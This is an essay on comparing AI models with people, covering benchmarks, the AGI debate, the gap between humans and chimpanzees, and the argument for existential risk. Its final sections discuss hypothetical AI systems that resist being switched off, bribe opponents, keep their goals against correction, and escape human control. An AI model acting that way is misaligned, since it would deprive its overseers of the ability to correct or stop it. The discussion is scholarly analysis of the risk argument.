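The models' most impressive results are in mathematics. When Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. People wrote the problems and know the answers, but the set covers so many branches of mathematics that probably no single mathematician could match this score.

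Models have also solved problems that nobody had solved before. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus warn against reading much into this. They note that models have solved some of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that some of these were obscure rather than deep, and the solutions mostly recombined known techniques. The warning is fair, since a problem may be unsolved only because few people have tried it, but it may not apply to more recent work. TNW reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts by an unpublished model, including a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. OpenAI says that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

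AI models have done less well at office work. In June 2026 the research group XLANG Lab released *OSWorld 2.0*, a set of 108 long tasks on a virtual desktop. One task is to submit an expense claim, which involves reading the policy, finding receipts in emails and bank records, and changing the claim when a new email arrives halfway through. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks. It scored 54.8 per cent when unfinished work also earned credit, so it often did much of a task but got something wrong. The models could click, type and write code well enough, but they forgot instructions, missed messages, and guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovering from mistakes.

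*AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports that by late August developers were claiming scores of 62.57 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73 per cent for Sai, an agent from Simular. These scores may include credit for unfinished work, so we can't safely compare them with the 20.6 per cent.

A newer test, *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), compares models directly with people. It has 48 tasks on each of six kinds of system, and 12 more that link a desktop computer to an Android phone. The human testers had basic computer skills and had not seen the tasks before. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

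| | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 95.8 |
| Web | 76.9 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 81.3 |
| Android | 72.6 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 66.7 | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 50.0 | 54.2 | 39.6 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Average | 77.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 58.6 |

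Each of the three models beats the people on some systems and trails them on others, so neither side dominates the other. All three score below the people on Windows, macOS and iOS. The overall ranking depends on how much weight each system gets. Astra averages 84.7 per cent on Linux, Android and the web, where the people average 74.7, but 50.0 on Windows, macOS and iOS, where the people average 77.8. An office that uses only Linux has good reason to rank Astra above these testers, but an office that uses only iPhones doesn't. The people do dominate DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model that scored below them in all seven rows.

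The strongest models also beat each other on different tasks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives separate versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index for the two subjects. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Models do worst at some physical tasks. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, all nine steered the robot through a warehouse without a mistake, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put a total of only five dishes in the rack.

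Most adults can do both jobs easily, but not by writing code to move a robot's fingers. A person who had to work that way might also load few dishes. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the failure is due to the models and how much to the robot and its controls. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, which Laurente-Ticong also describes, an Astra model stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts. With better control software, the same model succeeded in all 10.

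### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AI has general intelligence. They used a common definition, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, which means doing well in those areas rather than just adequately. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, they don't require a system to be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain or surpass people.

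Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The first is roughly the ability to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people in a written conversation that it is human. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have reached the first two levels. They also point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, without looking inside their heads.

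Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several replies to objections against calling AI models intelligent. One is that models don't need to set their own goals, because an oracle could be intelligent even if it only answered questions. Another is that they don't need a body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. A third is that it doesn't matter that models need far more data than children, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good as one who took a single year. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficient learning, would disagree with the third reply.

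The models' unevenness is not enough to refute this argument, because individual people are uneven too, and none of them can do everything that people as a whole can do. But in a comment published by Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out a problem with the definition. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics bring up tasks that involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring them is biased towards humans. They could leave those tasks out, but their conclusion would then cover fewer tasks than their definition suggests. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that they slip from "general intelligence" to the more specific term "artificial general intelligence".

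*Nature* later published replies. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to judging people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. We have no complete explanation of how people think, but we know that language models work by predicting tokens. Vannacci argues that token prediction is enough to explain the models' behaviour without assuming any intelligence.

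But knowing how a system works in general doesn't tell us what it has learned to do. Researchers knew that the Othello network predicted tokens, but they had to look inside it to find its record of the board. Vannacci's test also leads to the odd conclusion that we would have no need to assume people were intelligent if scientists could one day explain all human behaviour by the activity of neurons.

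In another reply, which also has a longer published version, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that benchmarks are easy to game and are weak evidence of how a system copes with new or uncertain situations. In one example, people and language models judged the reliability of various news sources. The people and models often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This kind of evidence is useful because it shows where good average results might not carry over. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite findings that few companies earn much from AI. That is weaker evidence about intelligence, since companies can also be slow to make good use of a capable new employee.

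### Can anyone refute a claim about general ability?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think general intelligence is a matter of degree, so they would not answer Chen and colleagues' question with a yes or no. They call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence", and expect machines to have a very different pattern because their design and history are so different. A machine with such a strange intelligence may be far better than people at some things and still make mistakes that hardly any person would make.

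They conclude that a model may have great general ability despite a few bizarre failures, and that a high score on one kind of test doesn't show broad ability. By this reasoning, a model that can't load a dishwasher may still have great general ability, and a high FrontierMath score is no reason to expect that a model can load one.

These rules only limit what a few results can show. Claims about general ability can still be refuted, even if a defender dismisses every failure as a blind spot. Suppose a company claims that its model can do at least 90 per cent of the tasks on a long, agreed list. A single failure is compatible with this. But if we pick 50 tasks at random and the model fails 15, the claim is almost certainly false. A model that met the standard would fail 15 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. The random choice matters because a critic who goes looking for failures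 could probably find 15 for any system, including a person.

The claim becomes irrefutable if the company never says which tasks or what pass rate it means, or removes tasks from the list when the model fails them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe general intelligence as success in a "broad enough" range of goals and environments, without saying how broad. Their forecast that people will probably keep some advantages over machines is similarly hard to refute, because even if a machine beat people on every known test, someone could still say that nobody had yet thought of the right one.

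### What a fair comparison has to fix

Many claims that models are superhuman rest on weak comparisons with people. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 studies in 2025 and concluded that the human results in them were often not rigorous or well documented enough to support such claims. One weakness is the choice of people. Those in OS-Omni were ordinary users, and a professional who uses a Mac all day would presumably have done better on macOS. Teams can also do better than individuals. If three people each had a 77 per cent chance of completing a task, and their failures were unrelated, at least one of them would succeed 98.8 per cent of the time.

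The same arithmetic applies to a model that gets three attempts, so a comparison also has to fix the number of attempts. Extra attempts help most when somebody can easily tell which one worked, as when a programmer can run the code, and much less when checking the answer takes as long as doing the work.

Time limits and tools also affect the comparison. The people in OS-Omni averaged about 3 minutes and 21 seconds per task. On most tasks, a model could take up to 300 steps of up to three minutes each, or 15 hours in all. But the models could see only the current screen and their last three steps, whereas the people could remember everything they had done. In OSWorld 2.0, most of the official results come from agents that worked mainly through the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a system that could also type commands directly to the computer, so its results on the same tasks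 are not directly comparable with those.

Anyone comparing people with machines must also specify how reliable the work has to be. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test of financial and other data analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could have been as high as 92.5 per cent, if it failed each of the other questions only once. Someone who can't check the answers should care more about the lower figure.

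METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures reliability together with the length of tasks. It records how long people take to do each task, then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent length is the human time for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's first figures were 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 per cent but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. The curve has the form

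chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent length and b sets how steeply the chance falls. With h at 137 minutes, b has to be about 0.81 to give 80 per cent at 25 minutes. We can then use the curve to estimate the length for other levels of reliability.

| Chance that GPT-5 succeeds | Time the task takes a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
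| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last two rows are rough estimates because they depend on the exact shape of the curve. Even the 50 per cent length depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026, after revising its set of tasks, METR estimated GPT-5's 50 per cent length at 214 minutes.

Which row matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A programmer with good automatic tests can use a model that fails half the time, but a bank customer can't. In one OS-Omni task, an agent sent the same transfer twice. But we should measure people's reliability the same way. OS-Omni's human testers failed nearly a quarter of its tasks, even though the tasks took them less than four minutes on average.

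GPT-5 is also far behind current models. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

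Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such charts greatly overstate what models can do in real work, because tests favour tasks with clear right answers. OpenAI's records of its own research support this. Its agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. This suggests that the tasks agents can complete half the time would take a person a few hours at most, rather than a week. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. But these figures also depend on which tasks are handed over by staff, who may choose harder ones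 as the models improve.

### Paid work and the word "superhuman"

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without defining intelligence itself. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say general intelligence arrived around then, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

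One clear advantage of an economic definition is that wages can supply the weights. *OSWorld 2.0* uses wages to estimate how much of the economy its tasks represent, and gives the largest share, 23.8 per cent, to preparing documents. But if the weights always come from current wages, a machine's success at a task can make that task count for less. Offices once employed many people to do arithmetic by hand, but hardly anyone earns a living that way now, so arithmetic would get almost no weight.

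Measuring work by wages also leaves out unpaid work. A parent's care for a child may not count as economically valuable, even though a nanny's does. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor treats this as part of a larger mistake. She argues that "superhuman" means having human powers to a greater degree, as Superman does. We don't call an aeroplane superhuman just because it is faster than a runner. In her view, AI models feel nothing and have no moral understanding, so calling them superhuman implies that being human consists of completing tasks efficiently. She worries that people will come to see themselves as slow machines. She says that playing with a child or making art is intelligent behaviour, even though it isn't a search for the most efficient solution.

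At a conference in 2023, Vallor asked Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who often warns about superhuman AI, why people use the word "superhuman" for machines that, in her view, lack the most important human abilities. Bengio asked in reply whether she thought her brain was not a machine, and why a silicon machine could not do the same computations. He was arguing that machines could one day have every human ability, which did not answer her question about the word.

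A better reply is that the claim concerns only performance. A chess program is superhuman at chess because it beats the best players, even if it feels nothing and chess matters little in a good life. Anyone who dislikes the word "superhuman" can say "better than the best people at chess" and mean the same thing. This reply answers Vallor when the speaker names the task, but it works less well for "superhuman AI" in general. Bengio defines this as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and Vallor reasonably asks whether everything a person does counts as a task.

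Tests can include some unpaid activities. OpenAI built a benchmark of everyday tasks by looking at surveys of how people spend their time and asking about 4,000 people what they would like help with, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Astra scored 80 per cent overall, compared with 49.3 per cent for a model from December 2025. It scored 90.4 per cent on planning meals for a parent newly diagnosed with diabetes. The people who proposed the tasks also wrote the marking guides. It is possible to write such a guide for a meal plan, but much harder to write one for keeping a parent company at dinner.

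## Humans and chimpanzees: what the gap between species shows

Hardly anyone needs a list of tasks to see that people are ahead of chimpanzees, whereas comparisons between AI models and people often depend on which tasks are chosen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, prominent writers who warn about AI, use the gap between people and chimpanzees to argue that intelligence is real even if nobody can define it. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that people have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the past thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. They add that people have walked on the moon and that the fate of the planet depends on people rather than chimpanzees. They conclude that something about human brains makes this possible, and they call it "intelligence".

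They compare intelligence with fire. People made fires long before they understood combustion, and fire burns people whether or not they know any chemistry. Similarly, a machine could transform the world before people agree on what intelligence is.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we must define intelligence precisely before we can discuss it. But it explains little about the difference, which might be one ability or several. A comparison between two species also can't show whether anything could be much more intelligent than people, or how much one person could achieve alone. People 50,000 years ago probably had brains much like ours, but none of them could have done prize-winning work in chemistry.

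### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

Human brains are about three times as large as those of other great apes. If a larger brain simply made all thinking more efficient, people should be ahead of them by a similar amount on every kind of problem. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this against the idea that young children are ahead mainly in understanding and learning from other people, and acquire most other human skills that way.

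The researchers tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans living at sanctuaries and care centres, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. Some were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward as its hiding place moved. Others were social, such as working out what a person was trying to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

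| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Using noise to find a hidden reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after watching a person solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following a person's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

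The children and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks overall, but the children did far better on social ones. The chimpanzees did better at several tasks, including using a stick, so neither group outperformed the other on every task.

Much of the social gap comes from one task, learning by watching, which had only three trials. The social score is the average of three groups of tasks, and this task is the only one in its group. Without it, the children would score about 69 per cent and the chimpanzees about 49, so the gap would shrink from 38 points to 20.

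Herrmann and colleagues also mention a different explanation, that the special human ability may be to infer causes nobody can see, and that other people's thoughts may be just one example. This would fit the results of the three physical tasks that required working out a hidden cause without using a tool, on which the children averaged 80 per cent and the chimpanzees 63.

Human testers may have put the apes at a disadvantage, since apes probably learn more easily from members of their own species. The researchers reply that earlier studies found no sign of this. They also found that the apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects, and that bolder apes did no better on the social tasks.

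The participants' ages are a bigger problem for interpreting the result. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were two and a half and their brains had many years left to develop. Their equal scores on physical problems therefore don't show that a human adult without any teaching would be no better at them than a chimpanzee. The researchers chose young children to limit the effects of education, but after that age brain development and education continue together, and the study can't separate their effects.

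### The chimpanzee that beat university students

*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported a task on which a chimpanzee did better than human adults. Five numerals appeared at scattered places on a touch screen for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them. The participant had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Someone guessing would be right once in 120 attempts.

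When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, both the students and a young chimpanzee called Ayumu were right about 80 per cent of the time, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. At 210 milliseconds, too little time to look around the screen, the students fell to about 40 per cent but Ayumu stayed near 80 per cent. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better memory for numerals than human adults.

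But Ayumu had practised a great deal and the nine students had not. The researchers also compared him, the best of the three young chimpanzees in the study, with the average student. His mother did worse than the students. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people became as accurate as Ayumu after practising. *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia* (Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh, 2013) reports that Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two students, who scored 93 and 97 per cent on the hardest version against Ayumu's 79. These comparisons used five numerals. Matsuzawa has also reported chimpanzees scoring about 80 per cent with eight, so we can't rule out that chimpanzees are better than people at harder versions.

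The first result mostly reflected practice, and Chollet objects to judging intelligence by skill for this reason. In another memory test, which required much less training, chimpanzees searched boxes for food and had to remember which ones they had already tried. The best remembered at least four boxes, and one young chimpanzee remembered more than seven, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. One of the researchers, quoted in SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, compared the chimpanzees' performance with that of seven-year-old children. Seven-year-olds can learn to read and do arithmetic, so a larger working memory is unlikely to fully explain the gap between the species.

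### General ability in other species

Psychologists can look for a general factor in animals by testing whether individuals of one species that do well on some tests also do well on others, or whether some species do better than others on most kinds of test. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) reviewed both kinds of evidence in *The evolution of general intelligence*.

Within species, the evidence for a general factor is best in mice. The factor usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in their scores, and mice that score highly on it also do better on separate tests of reasoning. The results for chimpanzees are mixed. A later analysis of Herrmann's data found no single factor in either the chimpanzees or the children. Researchers regularly find one in people, so the tests may have been poor at detecting it. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees a similar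 set of tests in 2014 and found a general factor. When they repeated the tests on 86 of the animals two years later, the results were stable.

The evidence is stronger across species. One analysis combined nine types of experiment on 24 groups of primates. A single factor, strongly related to brain size, correctly predicted 85 per cent of the rankings and put the great apes at the top. Another analysis covered 62 primate species and five kinds of behaviour, such as using tools, inventing new behaviour and deceiving others. One factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, about what we would get if every pair of behaviours correlated at 0.56.

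Burkart and colleagues warn that such percentages are higher when the sampled species differ greatly. Studies that analysed individuals from several species together generally found no general factor, perhaps because individual scores are less reliable than species averages. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) object in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* that general intelligence is only a statistical abstraction, not something an animal's mind contains. A similar argument about human g is more than a century old.

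Even if the factor is only a summary, it counts against part of Kelly's objection, because ranking seems to work fairly well among primates. Primates are much more alike than an octopus and a squirrel, though, and this doesn't show that machines belong on the same scale. The primate studies did not include people, so placing humans on that scale is also an extrapolation.

### Culture as the source of human power

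The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate the planet mainly because they accumulate culture, the skills and knowledge they learn from one another. Each generation inherits tools and techniques that no individual could invent in a lifetime. On this view, a person who had to survive without this inheritance would not be far ahead of a chimpanzee.

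One of Henrich's examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who died in 1861 in a part of Australia where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They had learned to gather nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha ate, but probably didn't know how to prepare it safely. They grew weaker even when they had plenty of it. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha looked after him. Burke and Wills had normal human brains and knew a good deal about their own culture, but lacked the local knowledge they needed.

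Henrich also imagines two populations. A "genius" has a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention during a lifetime, and a "butterfly" has a 1 in 1,000 chance. But each genius has only one friend to learn from, while each butterfly has ten. If a friend has the invention, the learner manages to copy it half the time. In the long run, the share p of the population that has the invention satisfies

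p = a + (1 − a)(1 − (1 − p/2)^n)

where a is the chance of inventing it alone and n is the number of friends. For the geniuses, p is 18 per cent. For the butterflies it is 99.9 per cent, although they are a hundred times worse at inventing.

If each generation learns only from the one before, the geniuses stay ahead for four generations, and by the seventh more than 99 per cent of the butterflies have the invention. The butterflies' eventual lead depends on inventions being easy to copy. If butterflies could copy from a friend only one time in a hundred, having ten friends would hardly help them.

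### The capacity for culture is also a mental ability

Learning from others requires abilities that chimpanzees mostly seem to lack. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. At first Gua responded to more spoken instructions than the boy did, but in nine months she never learned to speak. The two had much the same upbringing, so differences in culture can't easily explain why only the boy went on to talk.

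Henrich accepts that evolution gave people special abilities for learning from others. So do Herrmann and colleagues, who call their view the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" for whatever in human brains makes human achievements possible, which would include these abilities, so they can accept most of the cultural explanation. The explanations conflict only if someone claims that the gap comes mainly from individual reasoning.

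Even that conflict may be smaller than it looks. Burkart and colleagues argue that learning from others relies largely on general abilities. An animal that sees another open a nut, for example, still has to practise before it can do the same. In the study of 62 primate species, learning from others was one of several behaviours that correlated positively with each other. Evolution may therefore have improved individual and social learning together.

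A simple calculation shows how a small mental difference could produce a huge difference in achievement. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction f of the techniques it inherits and adds k new ones. The number of techniques stops growing when losses equal additions, at

number of techniques = k/(1 − f)

If a species invents one new technique per generation (k = 1), it ends up with 10 techniques if it keeps 90 per cent of them from each generation to the next, and 100 if it keeps 99 per cent. Doubling inventiveness only doubles the total. A modest improvement in copying, over many generations, could therefore be enough to produce the gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees, so Nobel Prizes are weak evidence of how much better an individual human brain is.

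### What the two explanations predict for machines

If human power comes mainly from individual reasoning, a machine that reasons better than any person should have a large advantage on its own, and tests against individual people would be a good way to anticipate that advantage. If culture matters more, a machine could be better at chemistry than every living chemist and still achieve less than the whole field, with its laboratories, journals and suppliers. Tests would then have to compare the machine with institutions such as universities and companies, which already do much more than any of their members could alone.

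The cultural explanation also implies that machines have some advantages. A language model is trained on much of what people have written down, which no chimpanzee can use. A person needs about twenty years to learn enough to work as a chemist, and the next person has to start again. Once a company has trained a model, it can run thousands of copies with the same knowledge, which is a simple form of what Bostrom called collective intelligence.

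Suppose 1,000 copies of a model each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a discovery, the same as one of Henrich's butterflies. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The other copies could read the result the same day, whereas the butterflies needed several generations to spread an invention. But if all the copies tried the same thing, the chance of a discovery would still be 1 in 1,000. Copies also share the model's blind spots, as copies of KataGo do, so they may be worse than a varied group of people at noticing each other's mistakes.

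One copy's discoveries don't automatically reach the others either. The copy has to write them down where the others can find them, or developers have to train them into the model. Mistakes can spread in the same way. Much of culture was also never written down, such as the feel for an experiment that scientists get from working beside someone experienced.

The calculation about techniques also suggests that the relative importance of copying and inventing can change. Before writing, people could easily lose what they knew, so better copying made a large difference. Now that books and computers preserve most techniques, f is close to 1, and growth depends mainly on how fast people add new ones. A machine better at inventing could therefore matter a great deal today, even if Henrich is right about the past.

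### Does the comparison with individuals miss the point?

A February 2026 article in The Conversation argues that claims about AI surpassing human intelligence rest on the wrong comparison, which it calls a "category error". Tests compare a machine with a single person on tasks such as passing an exam or diagnosing a disease. But people reason with a shared language and methods that others developed, and groups can outperform even their best members when they communicate well and have different perspectives.

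The article is right that beating individuals is not the same as beating institutions. A high score on a medical exam doesn't show that a model could run a hospital. But the article makes the opposite mistake when it compares human groups with single machines. It says that AI systems work in isolation and do not cooperate. That describes a chatbot answering one user, but developers also connect many copies of a model into teams that divide a task, exchange messages and check each other's work. Such teams may cooperate badly, but researchers can test how well they do it.

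The article also objects that AI learns from a narrow range of human culture. About 80 per cent of online content is in just ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak. This leaves a real gap, which could include the kind of knowledge that kept the Yandruwandha alive. But most human institutions work in only one or two languages, so they may not draw on a wider range of culture than a model does.

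Another argument is that developers are running out of human text, and that models trained on other models' output will amplify their errors. This is a risk when nothing outside the models checks the output, but less of one when something does. AlphaZero, for example, could learn from games against itself because the rules determined who had won.

The article concludes that AI will not surpass human intelligence until machines can take part in its collective, embodied and ethical side. That may be true if it means that machines must share human experiences and moral life, but it doesn't show what they could achieve without sharing them. To find out, we could give a research institute and a team of AI agents the same problem, budget and deadline. The institute should be allowed to use AI, since most now would. The test would then show whether the people still add something the machines lack.

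## Which sense of "smarter" the argument for existential risk needs

An existential risk is a danger of human extinction, or of a disaster so bad that humanity never recovers. Warnings that AI poses such a risk usually say that people could not control machines smarter than themselves, so a lot depends on what "smarter" means. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the warnings rely on two meanings at once. They summarise the usual argument roughly like this:

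1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon call the first premise the singularity claim. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. For example, a brilliant machine might want only to make as many paperclips as possible. The argument needs this thesis because an uncontrollable machine would not be much of a danger if its intelligence guaranteed that it was kind.

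### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the kind people have, but much more of it. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to given goals. General intelligence also includes the ability to examine and revise one's goals. Someone raised to believe that the purpose of life is to count grains of sand could come to doubt it. A machine far ahead of people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same, so the orthogonality thesis may be false for the machines the singularity claim describes.

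The alternative is to use instrumental intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine with only instrumental intelligence would be an existential risk. Go programs are already far better than people at finding means to one goal, but they evaluate only moves on the board. A dangerous Go program would have to notice things outside the game, for instance that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to look beyond the given problem as part of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can think about bribery couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

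### Can a machine question its goals and still keep them?

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon within months. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström 2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Häggström accepts that a superintelligent machine could think about its goals, but he argues that it could judge another goal only by the one it already has. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by how many paperclips would result, so it would almost always keep its goal. He describes one exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine changes its goal, and promises 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

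Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from accepting it. A superintelligent Go program could certainly consider whether killing everybody would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim may be false, and the program would then reject it, because intelligence includes not believing false things. If "bad" means "breaks the Ten Commandments", the program can accept the claim without caring about it.

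This is a good reply about means. But in Müller and Cannon's own example, the general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war. She changes her plans completely without questioning her final goal. People also often understand a value without sharing it. An atheist can know exactly what a religion forbids and feel no obligation to obey.

The reply is weaker about where goals come from, because it assumes the machine has one fixed final goal. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip machine couldn't realise that something else was worthier, Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason had never really had maximising paperclips as its goal. He admits this is slightly circular. People don't seem to have a single final goal, and thinking about our lives can change what we want. Häggström attributes this to human confusion, but a machine could be confused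 in the same way, especially if it learned from human writing.

Häggström concedes that his argument would fail if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent will act on them once it knows them. He notes that people might still not be safe, because if morality required maximizing pleasure, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with matter arranged to feel more pleasure than human brains can.

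To rule out the risk, Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection reliably leads to goals that are safe for people. A machine's ability to reflect doesn't guarantee this, since thoughtful people have often reached cruel conclusions. Their objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it does show that the argument needs a fuller account of goals.

The orthogonality thesis isn't informative enough about them either. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom's arguments show only that a very capable machine could have bad goals, but people treat this as evidence that it probably would. A highly skilled surgeon could want to harm patients, but few do, partly because of how hospitals train and choose surgeons. Similarly, an AI system's likely goals depend on how its developers train it, which the thesis doesn't cover.

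### Prediction and steering

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as a system's ability to predict the world and steer it. Their definition doesn't include reflection. Prediction means working out what will happen, and steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. It is hard to steer well without predicting, though a system can predict without steering, as a parole formula does.

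Goals matter only for steering. Suppose a chess program correctly estimates that three possible moves give it a 70, 45 and 10 per cent chance of winning. It plays the first if its goal is to win and the last if its goal is to let a child win. The predictions are equally useful for both goals. This is a small example of the orthogonality thesis, and it shows why two machines could make all the same predictions and still work against each other.

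Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals fits the argument for existential risk better than a definition based on human abilities, because the argument is about a machine that steers the world in ways that are bad for us. But it also makes part of the argument true by definition, since a machine much better than people at achieving its goals would be hard for them to stop if its goals conflicted with theirs. The main disagreement is about whether anyone will build such a machine and what its goals would be.

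Steering is also hard to measure, because the outcome depends on resources as well as skill. A billionaire with poor judgement may change the world more than a brilliant prisoner. To compare two agents' skill, we have to give them the same goal and starting position, as in chess.

### The argument without the word "intelligence"

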